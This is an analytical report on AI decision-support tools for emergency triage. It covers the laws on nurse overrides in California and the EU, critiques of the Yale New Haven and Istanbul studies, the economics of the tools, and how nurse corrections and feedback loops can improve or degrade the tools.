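The bill would require employers to allow an override "in a timely manner" whenever the professional judged, at the time, that it was appropriate for the patient. That standard matters because a careful override can still turn out badly. The bill would also bar employers from punishing staff for such overrides, including with a more burdensome schedule, a lost promotion or a bad performance review. Fines would be up to $76,987 per violation, and up to ten times that for repeated violations.

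Employers would also have to train staff in how and when to override the tool, what data went into it and where it might be biased. A committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including union members, would meet every quarter to review how well the policies were working. The bill would do much more than permit overrides, but it sets no minimum time per patient and no limit on how many steps an override may take.

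The bill's weakest part is its treatment of override records. Employers would have to prohibit sharing data on how often an identifiable professional followed or departed from the tool. This would stop a manager from circulating a list of the nurses who override it most. But the bill doesn't define "sharing", so a cautious hospital might stop compiling these figures even for the nurse concerned. In the Ontario study, some nurses predicted every admission and others none, so nurses would need their own results to learn when to trust their disagreements with the tool. The prohibition also doesn't apply in malpractice cases, where many nurses would most fear seeing the record.

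### California's new law

Two Californian bills got much further in the legislature. The California Nurses Association sponsored both, and its president, Sandy Reding, argued in National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* that nurses catch errors every day before they reach the patient. "Now the corporations want machines to overrule us," she said. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one, AB 1979, and vetoed the other, AB 2575.

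AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to AI that aids decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the "timing of care", which plainly includes triage. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) summarizes the final text. The law also prohibits health facilities from letting AI perform on its own any clinical function legally reserved for a licensed person. But the legislature weakened the bill's main duty before passing it.

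| Version | What health facilities would have to do |
|---|---|
| Early draft | Not use AI for activities that need a licensed professional's judgement, including patient assessment and diagnosis |
| April 2026 | Ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on the software's output, and that a licensed professional exercises independent judgement when approving one based on it |
| July 2026 and final law | Take reasonable steps to ensure that the professional retains the ability to exercise independent judgement |

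A National Nurses United fact sheet describes the early draft, which might have outlawed AI triage tools because triage is a patient assessment. The April version, in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), would have allowed them but required a nurse to think independently about a recommendation before approving it. The final law requires only that the nurse be able to think independently about the recommendation before approving it.

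Hospitals had argued that nobody could enforce the April wording. In *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, a letter to legislators from the California Hospital Association, Farouk (2026) objected that a hospital would be legally responsible for something "only the individual practitioner can actually do or fail to do". Farouk also complained that the definitions covered almost everything clinicians do with AI, including discharge summaries that software drafts from a recorded conversation. After the amendments, the association's *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* lists its position as neutral.

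Farouk has a point, because no employer can make a nurse weigh a recommendation properly. But employers decide how many patients each nurse sees, how many taps an override takes and whether it needs a signature. A duty to take reasonable steps could cover all three, though licensing boards and courts will have to decide whether it does. The boards can discipline licensed staff and seek court orders against unlicensed practice, but neither power would obviously help a nurse whose hospital makes overrides slow.

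A companion law, SB 503, requires developers to give hospitals documentation on a tool's training data, performance and foreseeable risks. *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (Holland & Knight, 2026) describes the law but mentions no duty to pass this documentation on to the triage nurse.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

The bill AB 2575 dealt with penalties and blame. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026) sets out the April 2026 version alongside the committee's changes. That version protected nurses who overrode a tool and nurses who followed one. Protecting those who followed a tool matters because a hospital that punished nurses only for following bad recommendations would push them towards overriding good ones.

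The bill would also have required hospitals to give nurses some of the information they need: what each tool was for, what inputs it used, what its known limits were, and that they were free to override it. The California Labor Federation argued that without such details, clinicians can't fully judge how reliable a tool is. A coalition of doctors, hospitals and health plans replied that the rules would "bury clinicians in unworkable disclosure requirements". The committee trimmed them in April. The disclosure section was gone by the time the bill passed on 31 August, and the summary in CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026) contains only the rules on retaliation and liability and a general statement in favour of professional judgement.

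The committee had also removed a ban on using technology to "replace or limit" a worker's judgement. The technology industry group TechNet and two other organizations had objected to the ban, arguing that software for finding tumours on scans already replaces part of a radiologist's judgement and that patients have benefited.

The liability rule was meant to stop companies from shifting the blame to the nurse. Suppose a tool puts a stroke patient in level 4, the nurse accepts the recommendation, and the patient is left disabled. The developer might argue that the nurse's failure to override was a "superseding cause", a later event that ends the developer's liability. AB 2575 would have barred this defence for developers and hospitals, though the April text still let them argue that the nurse shared the fault. The rule would have given developers a reason not to rely on tired nurses to catch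 their tools' mistakes, but the coalition said the bill's liability provisions would create perverse incentives.

In April, members of a committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists, worried that the bill's original ban on retaliation might shield employees from any professional accountability. The privacy committee then amended the bill to ban only retaliation "based solely on" an override or on reliance on the tool, and to state that workers must still meet the normal standard of care. Hospitals remained opposed. The California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* describes the bill as preventing them from acting against a worker "even when a patient is harmed".

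This overstates the amended text, which kept the duty to provide proper care, but it points to a real difficulty. If a nurse moves a man with crushing chest pain from level 2 to level 4 and he dies in the waiting room, the override and the poor care are the same act, so it is hard to see how the hospital could punish one without punishing the other. The word "solely" is also a problem for nurses, because a manager who resents a nurse's overrides can usually find a second reason for punishment, such as two late arrivals last month.

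Newsom gave two reasons for his veto, according to Holland & Knight. He thought the "solely based on" test impractical, even though the word "solely" was meant to make the bill acceptable. He also objected that the state labor commissioner, who would have handled complaints, lacks the medical expertise to judge standards of care. The second problem looks easier to fix, for example by having a panel of triage nurses advise the commissioner. Newsom praised the bill's aims and urged legislators to return to them.

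Hospitals also say that nurses don't need such a law. The California Hospital Association's *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026) says that clinicians already "hold full authority over care decisions". This may well be true of formal permission at most hospitals, but it doesn't address nurses who have the authority and expect a bad review for using it.

SB 947, another law that Newsom signed on 30 September, will give Californian nurses some protection. From July 2027, employers can't discipline or dismiss someone based on software output alone, and a person must find other evidence. If a hospital used software to score nurses on how often they overrode the tool, the score alone would presumably not be enough to discipline anyone. The law wouldn't stop a manager from reaching the same judgement without software. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson,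 2026) quotes Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, as saying that unions "still have work to do" on AI in healthcare.

### The European Union's oversight duty

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk in Annex III. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and decide in any particular situation to disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong.

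A tool that hid its reasons or locked its recommendation would therefore be hard to sell lawfully for emergency triage in Europe. Article 26 also requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A nurse who needs a doctor's signature for every change arguably lacks the authority, and one with 20 patients waiting may lack the support, though regulators haven't yet had to decide either point. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only when software identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, so this rule doesn't apply to triage.

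Article 14 doesn't cover retaliation, so a European nurse who fears punishment for an override has to rely mainly on national employment law. The duties for high-risk uses such as triage were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

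## What happened when emergency nurses were given AI recommendations?

Most of the studies so far compared nurses with a model whose answers they never saw, or followed nurses using older software with fixed rules. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, published in NEJM AI, Taylor, Chmura and colleagues (2025) studied nurses who saw recommendations from a machine-learning tool, TriageGO, while triaging real patients at three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven health system. The tool's developers at Johns Hopkins had already watched nurses use it in their own emergency departments, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* (2022).

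### Three departments, before and after

The departments switched the tool on at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. For each department, the researchers compared the 180 days before the tool was switched on with the 180 days after, a total of 174,648 visits. Once it was on, nurses saw the tool's recommendation before choosing a triage level. They also recorded whether they agreed with it, according to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news report that quotes the paper at length.

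Taylor and colleagues counted patients as needing critical care if they later died in hospital or went to intensive care. Nurses put 78.8% of these patients in levels 1 and 2 before the tool was introduced and 83.1% afterwards. The share left in the slower levels fell by about a fifth, from 21.2% to 16.9%. There was no significant change for patients who needed emergency surgery.

Nurses can always catch more emergencies by rating more people as urgent, but these nurses rated a smaller share of patients as urgent than before. The table uses counts from *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, and I calculated the figures for levels 1 and 2 by subtraction.

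| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| Level 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |

The departments saw 7,840 more patients after the switch, and nurses put about as many in levels 1 and 2 as before. More patients with minor complaints can't explain the whole shift, because nurses also put 4,478 fewer patients in level 3. The developers had complained in ACEP Now about the size of level 3 and wanted this shift.

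Older patients tended to move to more urgent levels and younger patients to less urgent ones. Chest pain became more common in the low-urgency levels, and shortness of breath in the high-urgency ones. The shift in chest pain isn't necessarily dangerous, because most young adults with chest pain aren't having a heart attack. If the tool had been sending many patients with heart attacks to fast track, the critical-care figure would probably have got worse.

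Patients also moved through the departments faster. The median time from arrival to the initial care area fell from 12 minutes to 8, and the median total stay fell from 311 minutes to 292. The shorter first wait accounts for only about four of the 19 minutes saved, so most of the saving must have come later in the visit, though this is a rough estimate because medians don't add up exactly. Fast track is a plausible reason, since patients there often don't need a bed.

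These results don't show that patients ended up healthier, because the researchers used death and intensive care as a reference standard for the triage level and didn't test whether fewer people died after the tool arrived. The 83.1% figure is also not unusually high. Wandl and colleagues' pooled estimate for the ESI without AI was about 82%, and nurses at Nguyen's Boston hospital put 87.6% of patients who became critically ill within a day in levels 1 and 2. The evidence for the tool is the rise from 78.8%, so it matters a great deal what else changed at the same time.

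### What else changed

The study had no concurrent control group, meaning a similar department without the tool over the same dates. If the dates in May 2021 and April 2023 mark the first and last launches, two of the three departments launched in spring, so their "before" periods were mostly winter and their "after" periods mostly summer.

A department with no AI could easily have more level 4 and 5 patients and shorter stays in July than in January, because winter brings flu, full wards and long stays, while summer brings more sprains and cuts. After adjusting for other differences between the two periods, the researchers still attributed 15.6 of the 19 minutes to the tool, but they list seasonal trends among the study's weaknesses.

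Covid might explain why nurses got better at spotting critical illness, though season is a less obvious explanation. The first department's "before" period would have included the winter of 2020–21, when some Covid patients looked fairly well on arrival and needed intensive care days later. Nurses would miss more of those patients with or without a tool. New software also tends to come with training and attention from managers, which might improve triage for a few months regardless of what the software recommends.

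The staggered launch makes these explanations somewhat less likely, because one bad winter can't account for an improvement at three departments that launched at different times, provided that each of them improved. I think the tool probably helped nurses find critically ill patients, mainly because they caught more of them while rating a smaller share of patients as urgent. I'm much less sure that the tool accounts for all 4.3 points.

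The manufacturer funded the study and employed some of its authors. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* discloses that Jeremiah Hinson, the Johns Hopkins physician quoted earlier, is entitled to royalties on the technology and works for a subsidiary of Danaher. Danaher also owns Radiometer, which sells the technology. Taylor reports research funding from Beckman Coulter, another Danaher subsidiary. People with a stake in the tool therefore helped decide what to measure and what to adjust for. That doesn't make the results wrong, but nobody without a stake has repeated the study.

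Beckman Coulter claims much more in its advertising than the paper reports. Its *How Yale New Haven is Enhancing Emergency Care with AI* promotes a webinar on how the health system "revolutionized" triage, and lists a four-hour reduction in the time to cardiac catheterization, a procedure to examine or reopen the heart's arteries. Moving a patient up a queue with a typical wait of 12 minutes could hardly save four hours, so nearly all of that reduction must have come from what happened after triage. Doctors may have acted faster because the triage level was higher, or something unrelated to the tool may have changed.

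### Nurses who agreed with the tool

Taylor and colleagues grouped nurses by how often they recorded agreeing with the tool. Nurses who often agreed generally did better than the tool alone, while those who seldom agreed did worse than it on every comparison.

A skilled nurse will match a good tool more often than an unskilled one, even without looking at it. Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 80 of 100 patients, one nurse is right for 90 and another for 60, and their mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. On average, the first nurse would agree with the tool on 74 patients and the second on 56. Because nobody assigned the nurses to agree or disagree, these results don't show that telling all of them to agree more would help.

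| Per 100 patients | Skilled nurse | Weaker nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse is right | 90 | 60 |
| Nurse and tool agree | 74 | 56 |
| They disagree and the nurse is right | 18 | 12 |
| They disagree and the tool is right | 8 | 32 |

Neither nurse pays attention to the tool, yet the nurse whose decisions match it more often is more accurate than the tool, and the other nurse is less accurate, as in the study. If a manager ordered the more accurate nurse to accept every recommendation, that nurse's correct decisions would fall from 90 to 80.

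The same order would raise the weaker nurse's correct decisions from 60 to 80. More generally, anyone who does worse than the tool on the same patients would do better by always accepting its recommendations. The Yale New Haven result is therefore a reason for concern about the nurses who rarely agreed with the tool.

Urging those nurses to agree somewhat more often has a less certain effect, because nobody can be sure which overrides they would give up. The weaker nurse overrides the tool 44 times. Giving up 22 of those overrides at random would add 10 correct decisions. But giving up all 12 correct overrides and 10 of the incorrect ones would leave two fewer correct decisions. That could happen if the nurse is timid about overruling the tool in unusual cases, where it is most likely to be wrong.

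Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, in a passage quoted in *What if AI ran ER triage?*, that the nurses who often agreed with the clinical decision support (CDS) tool may have "possessed greater clinical acumen independent of the CDS". Nurses may also have seen different kinds of patients. A nurse who works mostly at night, when more patients are drunk or confused, might disagree with the tool more often and make more mistakes for reasons unrelated to skill.

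In the study, the nurses who often agreed with the tool outperformed it, so they must have improved on it in the minority of cases where they overrode it. This is encouraging evidence for nurse override.

A hospital could test whether more agreement with the tool would improve accuracy by randomly choosing shifts on which the tool's triage level is already filled in. On the other shifts, nurses would have to enter their own level first. Nurses would probably agree with the tool more often when its level was already filled in. Because the same nurses would work both kinds of shift, any difference in accuracy could not be due to one group of nurses being better than the other.

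### The money

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, the 2026 paper that reported the counts above, is mainly an economic evaluation of the same three departments. Hospital revenue rose from $138.3 million in the 180-day periods before the tool was introduced to $153.7 million in those after it, largely because visits rose by 9.6%. The researchers measured revenue but estimated costs, assuming a 5.8% profit margin for the earlier periods and using two methods for the later ones.

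| Millions of dollars | Before | After, mostly fixed costs | After, costs in line with revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 138.3 | 153.7 | 153.7 |
| Costs | 130.3 | 133.2 | 144.8 |
| Operating margin | 8.0 | 20.6 | 8.9 |

The first method treats 70% of costs as fixed, because a department has to keep its rooms and most of its staff ready around the clock. An extra patient then costs the hospital little more than supplies and medicines, and the margin rises by $12.6 million. The second method, common in policy research, assigns roughly the same cost to every visit, and the margin rises by only $0.9 million. (The paper describes the cost per visit as constant, but it rises slightly in the paper's figures. With a truly constant cost, the gain would be about $3 million.) The first method is more realistic for a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool this year. It becomes less realistic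 over a decade, because a department that keeps adding patients eventually has to hire nurses and build rooms.

A more serious problem is that the researchers' headline gain includes revenue from the whole 9.6% rise in visits, although they attribute only a 5% reduction in length of stay to the tool. In their own model, a full department that works 5% faster can treat 5% more patients. They also calculate that a hospital could pay up to $66.02 per visit for a 5% gain before losing money. Over about 85,500 visits, that comes to $5.6 million, less than half of the $12.6 million.

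Even the $5.6 million figure depends on patients waiting to fill every space the tool frees up. Visits at the first department may have risen partly because patients who had avoided hospitals during the pandemic were coming back. If no extra patients come, the break-even price drops to $8.00 per visit, and reaching even that requires the hospital to use the time saved to cut overtime and agency staff. The hospital benefits financially by using the saved time to see more patients or by cutting paid staff hours, but nurses need some of that time to question the tool's recommendations.

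### The Istanbul study

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) compared three ways of sorting patients at a public hospital in Istanbul over 23 days in October and November 2024. Nurses triaged 6,000 adults with software from the Polish company Infermedica, 6,000 with the ESI, and 6,000 with the Manchester Triage System, a set of flowcharts common in Europe. The software takes the patient's age, sex and main symptoms, asks follow-up questions, and recommends a category.

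The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with Manchester (odds ratio 0.39). Complications affected 4.4% of Infermedica patients and 10.3% of Manchester patients, and average waits were 15 and 35 minutes, respectively. If the tool caused the difference in deaths, every hospital would have a strong reason to adopt it.

However, the groups don't look comparable. Boğa sorted patients by their condition, using vital signs at admission, symptoms and preliminary diagnoses, and says that he used the same definitions for all three systems. The worst category included 593 Infermedica patients and 1,198 Manchester patients. Randomized groups of 6,000 wouldn't differ that much by chance. Either the Manchester patients were much sicker to begin with, which would explain many of the extra deaths, or the triage system affected the measure of how sick they were. Boğa adjusted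 for vital signs and other differences, but that is much less reliable than comparing groups that start out alike.

It is also unclear how any patient could have been in the worst category. Its definition includes severely abnormal vital signs or a need for immediate treatment, but the study was supposed to exclude patients with unstable vital signs or a need for immediate lifesaving treatment.

The number of deaths is even stranger. The uncertainty range for the odds ratio, 0.32 to 0.47, is so narrow that it would require many deaths. Working backwards, I estimate roughly 150 deaths in the Infermedica group and 380 in the Manchester group, or about 6% of the Manchester patients. Deaths inside an emergency department are normally well under 1% of visits, even with the most unstable patients included. This hospital sees about 3,000 emergency patients a day, so a 6% death rate would mean around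 190 deaths daily.

The paper calls the study both randomized and observational. Boğa excluded people who visited more than once during the study period. Nobody could have known at a patient's first visit whether they would return, so at least part of the selection must have happened afterwards. Yet the nurses had to know which system to use when they assessed each patient. An ethics committee approved the study in June 2025, seven months after the last patient, and waived consent on the grounds that there was no intervention beyond standard care. But the hospital's standard care was a three-colour system, which was not one of the three systems being compared.

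Smaller details are also inconsistent. Reviewers checked 300 charts per group for triage errors, but the results appear as 57, 130 and 162 errors out of 6,000. In the satisfaction survey, all Infermedica patients gave scores of 8 out of 10 or higher, while all Manchester patients gave 8 or lower. The written definition of "recovered" includes patients who died in the department.

Boğa warns that the study can't establish cause and effect, and that staff may have been enthusiastic about a new system. Those cautions are too mild, because the design can't support an odds ratio of 0.39 for mortality. I wouldn't give that figure any weight until someone independent has checked the raw data. The study also has no results on how often nurses overrode the software, so we could learn little about override from it even if the mortality figure were sound.

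### Testing a tool by lot

A good randomized trial would deal with most of these problems, but few such trials of AI triage exist. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* reviews six studies published between 2020 and 2025 and describes them as observational, cross-sectional or system-development work. The smallest had 146 patients.

A Swedish trial of ambulance dispatch comes closer to what emergency departments need. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied adults whom a dispatch nurse had already judged to be low priority, at times when there were too few ambulances for the patients waiting. The researchers randomly assigned patients to be prioritized either with the help of a machine-learning risk score or in the usual way, so a hard winter or a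 new manager would have affected both groups alike. They judged the result by where the first available ambulance went. Because the trial was about choosing among low-priority callers by phone, a hospital can't use its results to predict how well nurses would triage with a tool at the front desk. The trial does show that researchers can randomize this kind of decision while nurses are at work.

Randomizing individual patients would be awkward in an emergency department because they share a queue. Moving one patient up makes another wait longer, and that other patient may be in the comparison group. Nurses who see the tool's recommendations for half their patients may also start to triage the other half differently. It would be better to randomize the date on which each department gets the tool, and to compare departments that have it with those still waiting. Yale New Haven's staggered launch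 was close to this design, but with only three departments, even a random launch order could have left the result to chance.

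## How can nurses' corrections improve a tool, and how can they mislead it?

Each time a nurse overrides a triage tool, the hospital gains a possible example of the tool making a mistake. Developers can use these examples to improve the next version, which is what most people mean by a feedback loop. But the term also covers a process that can make a tool worse, in which the tool influences nurses' decisions and developers then feed those decisions back into it as data. Both processes can happen at the same hospital, with the same records.

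### One override, from the front desk to the update

Suppose the man with kidney failure who has missed a week of dialysis arrives at a hospital that collects overrides. The tool recommends level 3, and the nurse moves him to level 2. The hospital's software should save his details, the estimated risks, the threshold and the model version used for the recommendation, along with the nurse's level and reason. At hospitals that let nurses move patients only one level, the software should also record which level the nurse wanted, or a large disagreement will look like a small one.

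An override shows only that the nurse and the tool disagreed, so somebody has to judge who was right. At the invented hospital A, the nurse was right in 90 of 200 overrides, so a developer who treated all 200 as corrections would teach the tool 110 wrong answers.

Someone other than the nurse who made an override or the company that sells the tool should judge whether the override was right. In *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) report that two in-house clinicians at Noora Health separately decided whether each of 769 messages from its messaging service was an emergency, using the same patient information that the tool had. They agreed on 83%, and the senior clinician decided the rest.

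Some of that 83% agreement would be expected by chance. Based on the published figures, two people answering at random, each choosing "emergency" as often as these clinicians did, would have agreed on about 54.5% of the messages. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the reviewers reached, which here is (0.83 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or about 0.63. Even clinicians working outside the live queue disagreed on about one message in six, so the "right" answer depends partly on whose judgement the organization chooses to follow.

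Reviewers in an emergency department also shouldn't see results that arrived after triage. If they know what a blood test showed two hours later, they will find it hard to judge what the nurse should have done at the desk. They shouldn't be told which of the two triage levels came from the tool, in case they trust software too much or resent it.

When the reviewers agree with the nurse, they look for why the tool's level was wrong. The nurse may have mistyped a heart rate and noticed too late. The model may have received all the facts but given them too little weight, or it may have estimated the risk well but the hospital had set the threshold too high. In the dialysis patient's case, the tool lacked information, so the hospital could add a question for patients with kidney failure and a rule that puts anyone who has missed a week of dialysis in level 2.

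Before releasing the change, the team tests the new version on old cases with known answers, to check that it catches this kind of patient without sending everyone with kidney disease to the front of the queue. The team then tells the nurses what changed, monitors alarms and overrides for several weeks, and keeps the old version ready in case they need to switch back.

### Choosing what to change

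The same complaint can lead to very different repairs. The times in the table are rough estimates, and a regulator's review can add months.

| What changes | Who can change it | How fast | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Senior clinicians | Hours or days | Adds false alarms or conflicts with another rule |
| Alert threshold | Hospital and developer | Hours or days | Trades missed emergencies against false alarms for every patient |
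| Prompt | Engineers, with clinicians | Days or weeks | Changes answers that had nothing to do with the complaint |
| Retrained model | Developer | Weeks or months | Changes predictions that nurses had learned to rely on |
| Nurses' training | Nurse managers | Weeks, then again for new staff | Makes nurses defer too much or too little |

A written rule is the most precise way to correct a tool, and at Noora Health, clinicians can add one without asking an engineer. A rule that only raises alarms can't make the software miss an emergency it used to catch, but the false alarms add up. If 40 new rules each cause one false alarm per 1,000 patients, that makes 40 false alarms per 1,000, more than the 31 critically ill patients per 1,000 in the Kaiser Permanente data.

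Moving a threshold is just as quick but much less precise. *MATRI* (2026) describes an assistant for questions about pregnancy and newborn care that scores how closely a message resembles a list of known danger signs. The assistant treats a score above 0.50 as an emergency and a score between 0.30 and 0.50 as needing same-day care. Lowering the 0.50 threshold would catch more emergencies of every kind, but it would also flag more messages that only resemble emergencies.

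Suppose the hospital's tool had put the dialysis patient's risk at 3%, and its threshold for level 2 is 5%. The written rule would have moved only him up. To catch him by changing the threshold, the hospital would have to lower it to 3%, which would also move up every other patient with a risk between 3% and 5%. If 80 of every 1,000 patients are in that range, only about three of those 80 would be critically ill.

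Prompts, the written instructions that steer a large language model, are harder to edit than rules because the model reads the whole prompt each time, so a sentence about dialysis can alter its answer about a headache. Noora Health had to run a full evaluation before every prompt change in its first system. *SIM-UT* (2026), which tested triage chatbots on simulated users, found that the underlying models failed in different ways and each needed its own series of prompt changes. One medical model kept writing answers too long for a phone screen even after the developers capped them at 600 characters. In some cases, prompt changes weren't enough and the developers had to alter the system around the model. A hospital that perfects a prompt may therefore have to start again when the supplier replaces the model.

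Retraining can fix errors that nobody knows how to write down as a rule. It also helps a model keep up with changes in patients and medicine. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested this with a model that predicts admission from emergency triage data. The researchers trained the model on records from 2016 and 2017, then ran it on records from 2018 to 2023. Its average accuracy was 83.0% without retraining and 85.9% with retraining every six months. Retraining every three months did no better, at 85.7%.

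The model that the researchers left unchanged still ranked patients well, with an area under the curve of 0.875, but its average daily error in predicting how many beds the hospital would need rose from 0.04 to 7.42. A model can keep ranking patients well while its predicted percentages drift, and triage thresholds depend on those percentages. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* argues that academic medicine has no systematic science of when and how to retrain models.

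Nurses can find a better model harder to work with. Suppose the old version is right about 90 of 100 patients and the new one is right about 93. The new version could have corrected nine of the ten old mistakes and introduced six new ones, which a nurse who has learned when to trust the old version won't expect. Ötleş, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, therefore propose judging an update partly by whether its ranking of patients is compatible with the old one. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) addresses the same problem. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls the nurse's side of this problem "update opacity", meaning that users can't tell how a new version differs from the last.

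If the reviewers decide that the tool was right, the tool shouldn't change. The nurse should hear why the tool was right, preferably along with the patient's outcome. Managers have to give this feedback carefully, because a nurse who hears only about bad overrides will probably make fewer good ones too.

### Corrections made in a hurry

Labels are the answers developers use to train or test a model. Nurses can supply thousands of them in the course of their work, far more than any expert panel. But Jagga and colleagues treat their own clinicians' labels as definitive instead, warning that nurses under time pressure make mistakes and don't always follow the protocol.

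When emergencies are rare, even a low rate of labeling errors can badly distort a tool's measured performance. Suppose 40 of 1,000 patients are emergencies, and hurried nurses label 95% of patients correctly, whether or not they are emergencies. The nurses will label 38 of the 40 as emergencies, along with 48 of the other 960, so more than half of their 86 emergency labels will be wrong. Judged against these labels, a tool that flagged exactly the right 40 patients would appear to miss 48 emergencies and have a sensitivity of only 44%.

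With enough data, a model can learn to ignore nurses' random mistakes, but not a mistaken habit they share. If hurried nurses tend to dismiss women who complain only of tiredness, a model trained on their labels will do the same.

Independent adjudication could remove most of the 48 wrong emergency labels. Two reviewers who each spent two minutes per label would need about three hours to check all 86 emergency labels. They wouldn't find the two emergencies that nurses labelled as routine, because nobody would send them those cases.

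### The patients nobody checks

Nurses look most closely at patients the tool has flagged. Suppose it flags 100 of 1,000 patients, 30 of whom are emergencies, and misses another 20 emergencies among the 900 it doesn't flag. Its true sensitivity is 30 out of 50, or 60%. If nurses check every flagged patient but find out about only two of the missed emergencies, perhaps because those two patients came back the next day, the tool's sensitivity will appear to be 30 out of 32, or 94%.

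The other 18 missed emergencies then enter the training data as patients who were fine. An update can also make the tool more dangerous while every visible number improves. Suppose the developer raises the alert threshold, which removes 30 false alarms and causes five more missed emergencies. Nurses will notice the fewer alarms at once, but if they still discover one in ten missed emergencies, they will probably hear about at most one of the five new ones.

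The remedy is to review a random sample of the patients the tool did not flag, whether or not anything looked odd about them. A random tenth of those 900 patients would contain two missed emergencies on average, and about one sample in eight would contain none, so the hospital would need to combine several weeks of reviews. Over ten weeks with the same numbers, reviewers would check 900 of 9,000 unflagged patients and expect to find about 20 emergencies, though by chance they might find anywhere from 12 to 31. Multiplying by ten gives 120 to 310 missed emergencies, against the 300 that the tool caught. The hospital could then say that sensitivity is between 49% and 71%, a wide range that still rules out 94%.

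At two minutes a patient, those reviews take one person 30 hours. Reviewers could learn more in the same time by sampling patients just below the threshold at a higher rate, as long as they give each of those patients less weight in the total.

### Labels that agree with the tool

Automation bias leads nurses to repeat the tool's recommendation in their own labels. Suppose a tool is right about 800 of 1,000 patients, and nurses working without it would choose the correct level for half of the other 200. When they see its recommendations, they correct only 20 of the 200 mistakes and accept the other 180. If they also never overrule the tool when it is right, their final levels match its recommendations in 980 cases. A developer who uses those levels as the reference standard will report that the tool is 98% accurate, when its true accuracy is 80%.

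If the developer also retrains the model on those levels, the training data will include 180 of the model's own mistakes, each approved by a nurse. Adam, Chang and colleagues warned about this in 2020, in a paper whose title includes the phrase "unintended feedback loops between models and future data causing model degradation". Their 2022 follow-up is about how errors grow when developers update models already in use. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (2024) cites both papers.

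*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) shows that a model's bias can grow even as its overall accuracy improves. The researchers repeatedly trained an image classifier as its training set grew from 50,000 pictures to 500,000 over 90 rounds, with earlier versions of the classifier labelling some of the added pictures. The classifier began with a bias towards answering "dog", and the bias grew, faster when 80% of the new labels came from the model than when 50% did. Overall accuracy still rose, by 1.6% and 2.4% respectively, because there was more data to learn from. Triage differs from sorting pictures, and nurses don't accept everything a tool suggests, but a hospital that watched only overall accuracy could still fail to notice a tool under-triaging one group of patients more and more while it got better on average.

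If nurses enter their own level before seeing the tool's for a random tenth of patients, the hospital also gets labels that don't depend on the tool, and a measure of the tool's influence. In the example, nurses would disagree with the tool on 10% of patients when they enter their level first and 2% when they see the tool's level first. In practice, some of that gap could be beneficial, because nurses also correct their own mistakes after seeing a good tool's level. Adjudicators can distinguish these corrections from undue deference by checking whether the nurse or the tool was right in a sample of the cases where the nurse's first level differed from the tool's.

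### Patients the tool helped to save

A tool can look less accurate when nurses successfully act on its warnings. Suppose it flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. Under the old system, 40 of them would have deteriorated, but nurses now move them up the queue, so they get treatment sooner and only 10 do. Care doesn't change for the other 900 patients, and 18 of them deteriorate.

| Same tool, same kind of patients | Nurses don't see the flags | Nurses act on the flags |
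|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 18 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Precision | 40% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 36% |
| Area under the curve | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The tool has prevented 30 patients from deteriorating, but its scores have fallen sharply. If the developer retrains it on the new records, it will learn that patients like these have a 10% risk. With a threshold of 15%, the new version would leave them in level 3. They would wait, and the share who deteriorate would return to 40 in 100.

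van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when this happens. Their simplified setting has patients who differ in one yes-or-no feature, and a hospital that used to treat either everybody or nobody. If it used to treat nobody and now treats patients with a high predicted risk, a fall in the area under the curve means that the tool helped, and a rise means that it did harm. If it used to treat everybody, the signs are reversed. Real triage falls somewhere between the two, since nurses already rushed many sick patients to treatment. A hospital therefore can't tell from the direction of the change alone whether the tool is helping.

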